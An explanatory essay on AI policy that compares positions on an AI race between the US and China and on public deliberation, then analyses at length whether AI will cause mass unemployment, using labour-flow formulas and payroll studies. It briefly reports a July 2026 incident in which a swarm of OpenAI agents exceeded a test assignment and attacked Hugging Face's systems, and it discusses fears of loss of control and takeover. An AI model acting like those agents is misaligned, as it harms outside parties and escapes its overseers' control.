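# How severe AI's disruption of society could be, whether AI is an arms race between nations, and what public deliberation can change

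## What the debate is about

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) policy are mostly about how much damage AI will do to jobs and society, whether nations, chiefly the United States and China, are in a race to build it, and whether the public has any say in what happens. Politicians, company executives and scholars give very different answers to these questions, and they rarely treat them separately. For example, someone who thinks a rival will build dangerous AI no matter what will see little point in asking citizens whether to build it. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as most earlier technologies did, will not think a country can win a race by building it first.

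### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that matter most here are American: OpenAI (maker of the chatbot ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, and Meta (owner of Facebook). Chinese laboratories are some months behind.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar a little higher, at the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and the paper suggests it would perhaps be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. Nobody has built superintelligence. Whether anyone has built AGI depends on the definition. A few writers say it has already arrived, while the 2,778 experts who answered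 a 2023 survey estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have moved earlier quickly since then.

Politicians and companies use these words loosely. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, and Meta calls the assistants it is building "personal superintelligence". A speech about superintelligence may therefore be about a machine that could outwit humanity or a program that helps plan everyday tasks such as baking.

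Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one of them can win. People can use this framing whether or not a race exists. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, treats most declarations of an arms race as political rhetoric, useful for demanding more spending or attacking whoever is in office. It also denies that having advanced AI guarantees a strategic advantage.

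Public opinion and public deliberation are also easy to confuse. Public opinion is what people tell a pollster without preparation. Public deliberation is structured discussion in which ordinary people hear evidence and arguments before they judge. Someone who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may not have thought about the subject before the call. If she spends a weekend reading briefing papers, questioning experts and arguing with strangers, she may give the same answer, but she will have heard the case against it. Researchers can measure how people's answers change by polling them before and after deliberation.

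### What AI can do, and who uses it, in late 2026

By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to OpenAI figures in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). About 200 million of the weekly users had joined within about two months, by the company's account in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. All of these claims come from companies that sell AI, and none of them measures lost jobs. The user count includes people who use ChatGPT for things like recipes, and programmers at AI companies are among the people most likely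 to adopt AI early. Less flattering evidence of capability came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond a test assignment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and the damage was small.

### The argument for speed and the replies to it

The usual argument for speed is short:

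1. AI will be hugely powerful, enough to settle which country dominates.
2. A rival will build it anyway.
3. So we must build it first.

In American politics, "we" means the United States and the rival is China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Donald Trump has put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he opposes slowing down on the grounds that the country must not lose its lead over China.

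Even if AI will be hugely powerful and China will build it, it does not follow that the United States should hurry unless coming second is worse than whatever goes wrong through haste. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, is one of the few advocates of speed to say outright that coming second is worse. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed in August 2026, he writes that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month advantage is very valuable, and a policy delaying American releases by a single month could put the lead at risk. He thinks falling behind would almost certainly harm national security more, and for longer, than any specific problem AI causes along the way.

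Advocates of restraint mostly agree that AI will be hugely powerful, but some reject the claim that a rival will build it anyway. Rendall and colleagues hold that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public words or conduct to suggest that it is trying to get there first. This evidence is only suggestive, since a government that meant to win would have good reason to keep quiet, and they do qualify their claim with "at any rate in public". Their more interesting claim is that American talk of a race could start one. If Beijing comes to believe that Washington is racing, it may feel that it has to race too, and then "they will build it anyway" becomes true because enough Americans acted on it.

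Others dispute the conclusion without disputing the premises. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions making a race to superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If the winner would gain lasting dominance, the loser has a motive to go to war before that happens, and competitive pressure pushes developers to build the system before they know how to control it. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong.

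That objection is hardest to answer for those who make the largest claims about AI, because a larger prize is harder to hold on to, but it is not a refutation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work when the dangerous stage arrived. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would want to use its lead that way and that China would wait while it did. Zuckerberg instead proposes giving powerful AI to billions of people, so that many systems check one another and no single one takes over. He concedes that a system that kept improving itself might outgrow all the others combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. His answer is for companies to build so much computing capacity that they can devote some to self-improvement and still keep the large majority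 working on goals that people set, which would require a great deal of construction and a great deal of trust in those companies.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the best-known advocate of a middle position between speed and restraint. He accepts that AI will be hugely powerful and that authoritarian states will build it if democracies do not. He concludes that democracies should stay ahead but also slow down. He changed his mind about the pace because of AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

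Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. Research and development would resume, slowly, only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

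Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how much time is needed to reduce the risk from AI. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low takes many years, far more than the American lead provides, so he sees no alternative to a deal with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months, or thirteen to fourteen if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely behind American ones. On that estimate, a slowdown would shrink the lead less than it seems, because Chinese laboratories would have less to follow. But even the longer lead is far short of the "many years" that Lifland wants.

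### Four positions

People disagree about how severe the disruption will be and whether the race is real, which gives four positions, each with a serious defender. Amodei and Zuckerberg both think the race is real. Amodei expects severe trouble, and lists loss of control (AI acting against its developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct), cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Zuckerberg predicts that employment will grow over time, though he admits the adjustment will be challenging. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an abundance of jobs* (2026) presents his essay as a reply to the job-loss predictions of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

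Rendall and colleagues expect the disruption to be severe, up to and including human extinction, and think the race can be avoided. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to expecting neither upheaval nor a race in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". In the passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they contrast their view with the idea of AI as impending superintelligence, and expect downsides like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

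| | The race is real | The race is not (yet) real |
|---|---|---|
| **Disruption severe** | Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies and that limit the speed of development, while the US keeps advanced chips from China. | Rendall and colleagues want the US to put AI safety first, alone and together with China, and to avoid provoking a race. |
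| **Disruption mild** | Zuckerberg, for Meta, wants faster building of power and data centres, continued export controls on chips, and no policy that slows American releases. | Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society resilient to surprises, without drastic interventions. |

Amodei makes his demands for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his condition for any slowdown is that Beijing must not overtake the United States and its allies.

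Some placements in the table are approximate. The "mild" row groups people by how much harm they expect, regardless of how powerful they think AI will be. Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years and ranks it among the most important technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor are in the same row because they doubt that AI will develop this way. Zuckerberg's view of how powerful AI will become is much closer to Amodei's than to theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor's column is also partly an inference. They write about the technology, and the idea that nobody can win a race to a normal technology is more a consequence of their view than a reason for it.

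Two of the four positions belong to men who run AI companies, and in each case the policy suits the company. Meta gives some of its models away and wants fewer restrictions on how it trains them. Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in its latest reported quarter according to Mediasat, already works with the kind of outside evaluators that Amodei wants the law to require everyone to use. Zuckerberg says he cannot understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it, which is a fair question. Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful builders make everyone safer by being at the front than by staying out. He may be sincere, but the argument also justifies his company's business.

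The table leaves out the public. The dispute over the race matters most to the public's role, because if a delay of one month can lose the lead, no country has time for citizens to study the matter and report back. Amodei says one benefit of a slower pace is that society would have more time for "the necessary public deliberations". Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes an informed public debate harder to hold even where there is time for one. In Meta's essay, people have their say as individuals, each directing an AI towards what matters in their own life. That gives them control over their own assistants, but not over whether their employers replace them with AI or whether a company trains a more powerful model, which are the decisions that people who ask for public deliberation usually have in mind.

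## The argument that AI will cause mass unemployment

Amodei made the best-known forecast of mass unemployment from AI. He said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026). For the forecast to come true, it would have to reach at least two and a half times that rate by May 2030.

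The two numbers in the forecast measure different things. Half of all entry-level office jobs could disappear without causing much unemployment if the people who would have held them found other work. Several steps lie between a machine becoming able to do a job and a person becoming unemployed, and people on both sides of the debate tend to leave some of them out.

### From exposure to unemployment

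A first-year associate at a large law firm might spend much of her week on document review, reading thousands of emails and contracts to find the few that matter to a case.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If document review fills 60% of an associate's hours and AI can do it, her job is 60% exposed, even if her firm has never bought any AI. Automation happens when the firm hands the review to a machine. Displacement happens when people lose jobs, or aren't hired, because a machine does the work. If the firm automates its review and then hires five associates next year instead of ten, it has displaced five people, probably without their knowing, even though it fired no one.

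In American statistics, someone is unemployed only if she has no job and is looking for one. A displaced associate who takes a compliance job at a bank is not unemployed, and neither is one who gives up looking. The wage share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay, can fall even when everybody has a job. If the firm bills its clients as much as before but pays half as many associates, the difference goes to the partners and to whoever sells the firm its AI.

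Many of the alarming percentages about AI and jobs are estimates of exposure, meaning how much work AI could do. News Ghana's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Halve Entry-Level Office Jobs* reports that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study found AI can already perform work equal to 11.7% of the US labour market. Ian Goldin, an Oxford economist, writes in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* that his research group considers up to 50% of American and British jobs vulnerable to automation. The second figure is about four times the first, partly because it covers what may become possible rather than what AI can do now, and neither is a forecast of unemployment.

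People read an earlier estimate of exposure as a forecast of job losses. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, also at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment*. They had machine-learning researchers judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations, based on how much each requires skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They estimated that occupations with 47% of American employment were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Newspapers took this to mean that 47% of jobs were about to disappear. Thirteen years later, about 164 million Americans have jobs, roughly 20 million more than in 2013.

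Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do, and wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. One weakness of their method was that it treated each occupation as a single unit. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks of individual workers in a 2016 paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. People with the same job title do different things, and most of them do something that is hard to automate.

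Some of the scores look odd today. Frey and Osborne gave paralegals a 94% chance of being automatable and lawyers 3.5%, largely because they thought originality and social skill would protect lawyers. They did not anticipate chatbots that draft legal arguments. Their record is a reason to be sceptical of such estimates in general, including those that find a job safe.

### What Amodei has said since

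Amodei repeated his warning in a softer form in a television interview in November 2025. He said that AI would first help junior staff in finance, consulting and technology and later replace them, but admitted that the scale and timing were hard to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. His warning was stronger in his January 2026 essay, where he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and feared that it could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

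By May, Amodei sounded more optimistic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes him on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, saying that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and become ten times as productive. Lichtenberg suggests that either Amodei had seen new evidence or talk of a bloodbath had become politically damaging for his company. A month later, Amodei wrote that there was still "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", and that this might be intrinsic to a technology that copies human thinking so broadly.

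The June version gives no percentage or date, which makes it more modest than the 2025 forecast but also nearly impossible to prove wrong. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to have noticeably raised unemployment in a year's time. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a clash between McCrory and Amodei. They do clash in tone, but McCrory was talking about the year to July 2027 and Amodei's range runs to 2030, so they could both be right.

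### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting mass unemployment goes roughly like this:

1. AI can do the tasks that make up a large share of jobs, or soon will.
2. Firms adopt it quickly.
3. It replaces workers more than it helps them.
4. Displaced workers find new work too slowly.
5. Policy does not cushion the fall.

Mass unemployment follows only if the first four are all true. The fifth is mostly about how much people suffer, since unemployment benefits make it easier to live without a job but do not create jobs. Some policies, such as tax credits for firms that keep their staff, might also prevent some of the unemployment.

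### Whether AI can do the work

McCrory has the best objection to the first premise. The US Labor Department catalogues occupations and their tasks, and he found no occupation in which Claude handles every task. AI is good at some tasks and bad at others that look no harder, so people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. He adds that people who know their field well succeed with Claude more often and recover better when something goes wrong. This suggests that AI is not simply a substitute for expertise.

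One reply is that AI can reduce employment without doing a whole job. If it does most of the document review, a law firm needs fewer associates, even though the remaining ones still interview witnesses and check the machine's work. A second reply is that McCrory describes how people use Claude now, while Amodei's forecast is about systems that will exist years from now. In the November 2025 interview, Amodei said that AI had gone from the level of a smart high school student to nearly that of a smart college student in about two years.

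McCrory's finding is therefore good evidence that AI cannot yet eliminate entire occupations. But Amodei's forecast requires only that a firm can do without half of its junior staff, and the finding is much weaker evidence about that.

### How quickly firms will use it

Amodei and the other people Axios spoke to expect firms to switch from people to AI almost overnight, once business leaders see how much money they can save. Firms would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace existing staff with AI. Axios says its own managers already have to explain why AI won't be doing a job before they get approval to fill it.

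However, firms have usually taken a long time to reorganise around new machines. The standard example is the cash machine. Lichtenberg notes that the number of bank tellers took two decades to fall sharply after its introduction. A law firm that wants to automate document review also has to worry about missing an email that could lose the case, and about having to explain the error to its client.

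Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, turned this kind of caution into a number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method is to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over or assist by the average saving on each:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, are exposed to AI. He then assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. In the experiments he uses, AI reduced labour costs by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the saving on the whole task is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point per year.

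His critics mostly dispute the 4.6%, and in particular the 23% behind it. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and software that interprets images is a poor guide to software that reads contracts. The figure also depends on the price of AI, since a task that is not worth automating at one price may be well worth automating after the price falls by 90%. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence, and their median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth per year, ten times his.

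Different assumptions could explain why they are so far apart. If firms used AI for all of the exposed 20% of tasks, the gain would be 2.9% instead of 0.66%. If AI could do half of all tasks at half the cost, the gain would be 25%. Acemoglu's calculation seems sound for the AI of 2024, if it spreads as fast as earlier software did. But someone who expects AI to be able to do most office work by 2030 will learn little from the result, because they reject its inputs. The formula also leaves out any inventions that AI makes, and Amodei expects a large part of the growth to come from faster science.

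Automation can put people out of work even when it barely raises productivity, because a company may replace a worker with a machine that is only slightly cheaper. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Suppose a company replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot that costs 5% less and serves customers about as well. The staff lose their jobs, and the company saves too little to cut prices or increase spending enough to create work for them elsewhere.

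In October 2026, Goldin made a similar argument about the whole economy, predicting both weak growth and heavy job losses. He says AI may double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but these make up only about 20% of the American and British economies, so total output would rise by only 20%. He thinks AI will do little for care work, construction or hospitality. He adds that data centres may push up energy prices and interest rates and that longer lives will increase spending on elderly care, and he is sure the $2.4 trillion investment boom will end in a crash.

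The word "only" understates a 20% rise in output over ten years. That is about 1.8% a year, which would nearly double the 2% growth that Goldin gives as today's rate, and it is thirty times Acemoglu's estimate. Goldin's forecast of weak growth therefore depends almost entirely on the energy costs, the ageing and the crash. American output grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The slump Goldin describes has yet to begin, which is consistent with his forecast because he expects the building of data centres to raise growth for a while.

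### Helping workers and replacing them

Optimists about the third premise usually appeal to William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist. He noticed that when steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, Britain burned more coal in total, because steam power had become cheap enough for many new uses. Similarly, if AI makes lawyers more productive, legal services become cheaper, more people can afford them, and there may be work for more lawyers.

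Jobs can survive a rise in productivity, but only if demand for the work rises as much. Suppose AI lets an associate at a law firm handle ten times as many cases, and the price of a case falls to a tenth. The firm needs the same number of associates only if clients bring it ten times as many cases, which means they spend as much in total on legal work as before. If they bring five times as many, half of the associates have nothing to do. People probably want far more legal help than they can now afford, but it seems less likely that companies want ten times as many lawsuits. Clients spend the money they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere, though perhaps not for lawyers.

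Amodei's remark about the remaining 10% of the job is a separate argument, about bottlenecks. He connects it with Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the slowest component limits the speed of the whole system. If AI reviews the documents in minutes but a person still has to decide what to tell the judge, those decisions limit how many cases the firm can take, and people who are good at making them become more valuable.

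In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and Neil Thompson find that who gains when a machine takes over part of a job depends on which part it takes. If it takes the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. More people can do the job when the machine takes the expert tasks, but it pays less. Document review is the easy part of a lawyer's work, so automating it should help experienced lawyers and hurt new law graduates, who earned a salary and learned by doing it. Autor has also argued that AI could help people with less training do expert work, as when a nurse handles cases that used to need a doctor.

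Amodei himself replied to these points in the same conversation with Dimon, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and may strain the economy in ways they did not. New demand takes time to appear. The remaining 10% may also shrink while people are still moving into it, so workers who retrain for tasks AI cannot do now risk finding that it can do them a year later.

Anthropic's data showed in 2025 that most people use AI as an assistant, which is little reassurance about jobs. If an assistant doubles what each associate can do, the firm needs only half as many associates unless it finds more work. Amodei said companies can choose to do the same with fewer resources or to do more with the same resources. He said the second "requires creativity", but it also requires customers for the extra work.

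### Whether displaced workers find new jobs

In the past, new kinds of work have replaced old ones. Autor and his colleagues found that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940. No one in 1940 could have listed those occupations, so optimists' inability to name the jobs of 2050 is not a reason to reject their view.

In his January essay, Amodei answers that the new jobs will probably be the kind of cognitive work that AI can also do, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. Farm workers displaced by tractors could move to factory and office jobs that tractors couldn't do, but workers displaced by AI might find that it can do their new jobs too. Ojha adds that Amodei sees AI advancing from lesser to greater ability in every office profession at once, so a displaced associate might not find work in neighbouring professions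 either.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models work as a set of tasks that range from simple to complex, which AI automates starting with the simplest. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages, while investment in machines makes those tasks more valuable, which raises wages. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If people can only manage tasks up to a certain complexity and AI reaches that limit, wages collapse, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages can also fall before that point if automation outpaces investment.

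Economists often object that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI were better at every task, it would be most profitable to use it where its advantage over people is greatest and leave the rest to them. This is true, but it shows only that there would be jobs, not that they would pay enough to live on. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone who wants to work can, even after wages have collapsed. Unemployment arises when the wage that employers offer falls below the legal minimum or below what people will accept. If AI could do everything, the share of income that goes to wages might collapse, with unemployment as one symptom. A safer hope is that people will go on paying for some work, such as nursing or live music, because a human does it, although that is a guess about what people will want.

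For the next few years, though, the question is how fast people lose jobs and how fast they find new ones, and this can be calculated. Let *s* be the share of employed people who become unemployed in a month, *f* the share of unemployed people who find a job in a month, and *u* the unemployment rate. Unemployment stays constant when as many people become unemployed as find work:

s × (1 − u) = f × u, and therefore u = s / (s + f)

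If 1.2% of workers become unemployed each month and 27% of the unemployed find work each month, unemployment settles at 4.3%. For it to settle at 10% with only one of these rates changing, the share of workers becoming unemployed would have to rise to 3%, or the share of the unemployed finding work would have to fall to 10.8%.

Current figures differ slightly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026), 1.56 million of 163.2 million employed Americans became unemployed that month, and 1.87 million of 7.1 million unemployed people found work. The table shows what these rates imply and how they would have to change to produce the unemployment Amodei forecasts.

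| | Become unemployed each month (*s*) | Find work each month (*f*) | Unemployment (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 0.96% | 26.2% | 3.5% |
| Job loss triples | 2.9% | 26.2% | 10% |
| Job finding falls by two-thirds | 0.96% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Job loss doubles and job finding falls by a third | 1.9% | 17.2% | 10% |
| Job loss rises nearly sevenfold | 6.6% | 26.2% | 20% |
| Job finding falls by 85% | 0.96% | 3.8% | 20% |

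October was not unusual. In data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), *s* was between 0.78 and 0.98% and *f* was between 23.6 and 26.4% in the four months before October.

The actual unemployment rate in October was 4.1%, against 3.5% in the first row. The formula's result is too low because it ignores people who are neither working nor looking for work. In October, more people became unemployed by starting to look for a job (1.81 million) than by losing or leaving one. Including people outside the workforce as a third group, with October's rates of movement in every direction, raises the result to 4.0%. This group matters for the argument about AI because it includes graduates until they start looking for their first job. If law firms stop hiring, as Amodei expects them to do first, the damage will appear in *f* and in the number of graduates who start looking and find nothing, while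 *s* will barely change.

The formula also shows how much unemployment depends on how quickly people find new work. At a rate of 10%, about 17 million people would be unemployed, 10 million more than now. If AI destroyed 10 million jobs evenly over five years, and everyone who lost one found another as quickly as unemployed people do today, AI would add about 170,000 job losses a month to the 1.56 million that occur anyway. Unemployment would rise by less than half a percentage point. Even if all 10 million jobs went in one year, it would rise by about 1.8 points. The effect of Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, spread over a decade, would be very small.

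So anyone who expects unemployment of 10 to 20% has to believe either that AI will destroy jobs several times faster than this or that the people who lose them will have much more trouble finding work than today's unemployed. The second is easier to believe, because people displaced at the same time from similar jobs compete for the same vacancies. Goldin points out that new jobs tend to be far from the ones that disappear, and that people in the US, Britain and northern Europe move half as often as they did fifty years ago, largely because of housing and childcare costs.

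In November 2026, 28% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which the job site Indeed considers the highest share outside a recession since 1950, according to Infokava's *Ринок праці США несподівано просів* (2026). If all unemployed people had the average one-in-four chance of finding work each month, fewer than one in five would have been looking for that long, so some evidently have a much lower chance. There is no sign yet that AI is the cause, and economists disagree about how worrying the figures on long searches are. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, argues that the median length of unemployment is misleading and expects the unemployment rate to keep falling into early 2027.

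### What governments could do

The objection to the fifth premise is that governments already know how to support people who lose their jobs. Anthropic (2026) reviews the evidence in a policy framework with three tiers, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. The US extended unemployment benefits during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic. The extra benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work.

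Other measures have a patchier record. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. In the US it appears to have raised employment enough to pay for itself, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has had mixed results, while shorter programmes tied to particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly. Tax credits for firms that keep their workers can save jobs but also prop up unproductive firms. Dimon, who favours help of this kind, cited the programme for workers who lost their jobs to trade after the North American Free Trade Agreement, but conceded that it had not worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

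Those who think policy will fail can point to how slowly governments act. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the volume of claims, and they took months to put emergency extensions in place. The larger doubt is whether governments can afford to compensate people who lose out. Goldin argues that indebted governments in slow-growing economies will be unable to, while Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for it. The answer depends on how much AI will add to productivity. AI capable enough to replace workers throughout the economy should also produce enough wealth to support them, and then the obstacle is political. So-so automation displaces workers without raising productivity enough to generate the extra tax revenue needed to support them.

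Even with fast growth, governments would have to change what they tax. Anthropic notes that effective tax rates are much higher on labour than on capital, so if income moves from workers to the owners of machines, the state collects a smaller share of it just when it needs to spend more. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models, and Axios thought this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as he expected. To raise $1 trillion a year at that rate, the companies would need annual revenue of about $33 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. Replacing the income of millions of households would require a much higher rate.

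Anthropic accepts that retraining and job matching may not restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. If disruption outruns the economy's ability to adapt, with unemployment at around 10%, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives that slow the rate at which firms replace workers with AI. These would have to apply to every firm in the field, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

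## What employment data show so far

No study of employment records has yet found mass job losses from AI. The best evidence of harm is for Americans in their early twenties in jobs that AI can partly do, and economists disagree about whether AI is the cause even for this group.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Much of the argument is about one study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings that other researchers produced with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4, and count how many people of each age work in each group.

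Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed jobs had in 2022, they had about 89 in June 2026, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the other jobs.

The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample, because fewer than a tenth of the workers are that young and only 57% of those were in the two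 most exposed groups.

Reduced hiring explains the gap better than firing does. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to it from those where they mostly use it for help. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in delegation, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Employment showed no clear decline where people mostly used Claude for help. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, do not easily explain why young people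 would be hurt only in occupations where people delegate to a chatbot.

### Separating AI from trouble at particular firms

Young people in exposed jobs may happen to work for firms that did badly for other reasons, such as software companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare workers within the same firm:

1. They split each firm's young workers into the five exposure groups.
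2. They allow for each group's usual size, since a bank always employs more analysts than cleaners.
3. They remove whatever happens to the whole firm in a given month.
4. They measure how far the exposed groups still fall behind the least exposed one.

Suppose a bank loses money and employs 20% fewer young cleaners and 20% fewer young analysts. The method finds no effect of exposure, because the whole bank shrank. If the number of analysts instead falls by 25%, the method attributes a decline of about 6% to something specific to analysts (75 is 6% less than 80). As an equation:

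log(expected employment) = α(firm, group) + β(firm, month) + γ(group, month)

Here α is the group's usual size in that firm, β is everything that affects the whole firm that month, and γ is the difference that remains between the groups.

The result is a decline of about 7% in the most exposed group and about 10% in the next one, both statistically significant. Much of the raw gap therefore disappears. Among firms with many young workers in every group, the decline in the most exposed group is about 5% and could be due to chance. If exposure to AI is causing the declines, it is also a little odd that the decline is smaller in the most exposed group than in the second most exposed.

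Earlier editions of the study led with the firm-adjusted estimate, which was 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September. The August 2026 edition leads with the raw gap, on the grounds that it requires no modelling choices. The raw gap grew from 15% to 19% in about a year. The 13% and 19% figures are not comparable, because the first is firm-adjusted and the second is raw. The firm-adjusted estimates have also been more sensitive to changes in how the economists process the data.

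Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are alike in ways other than AI exposure, because comparing workers within a firm cannot remove a shock that hits an occupation at every firm. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What they hold constant | Difference in percentage points |
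|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 (weak evidence) |
| All three | −8 (not statistically significant) |

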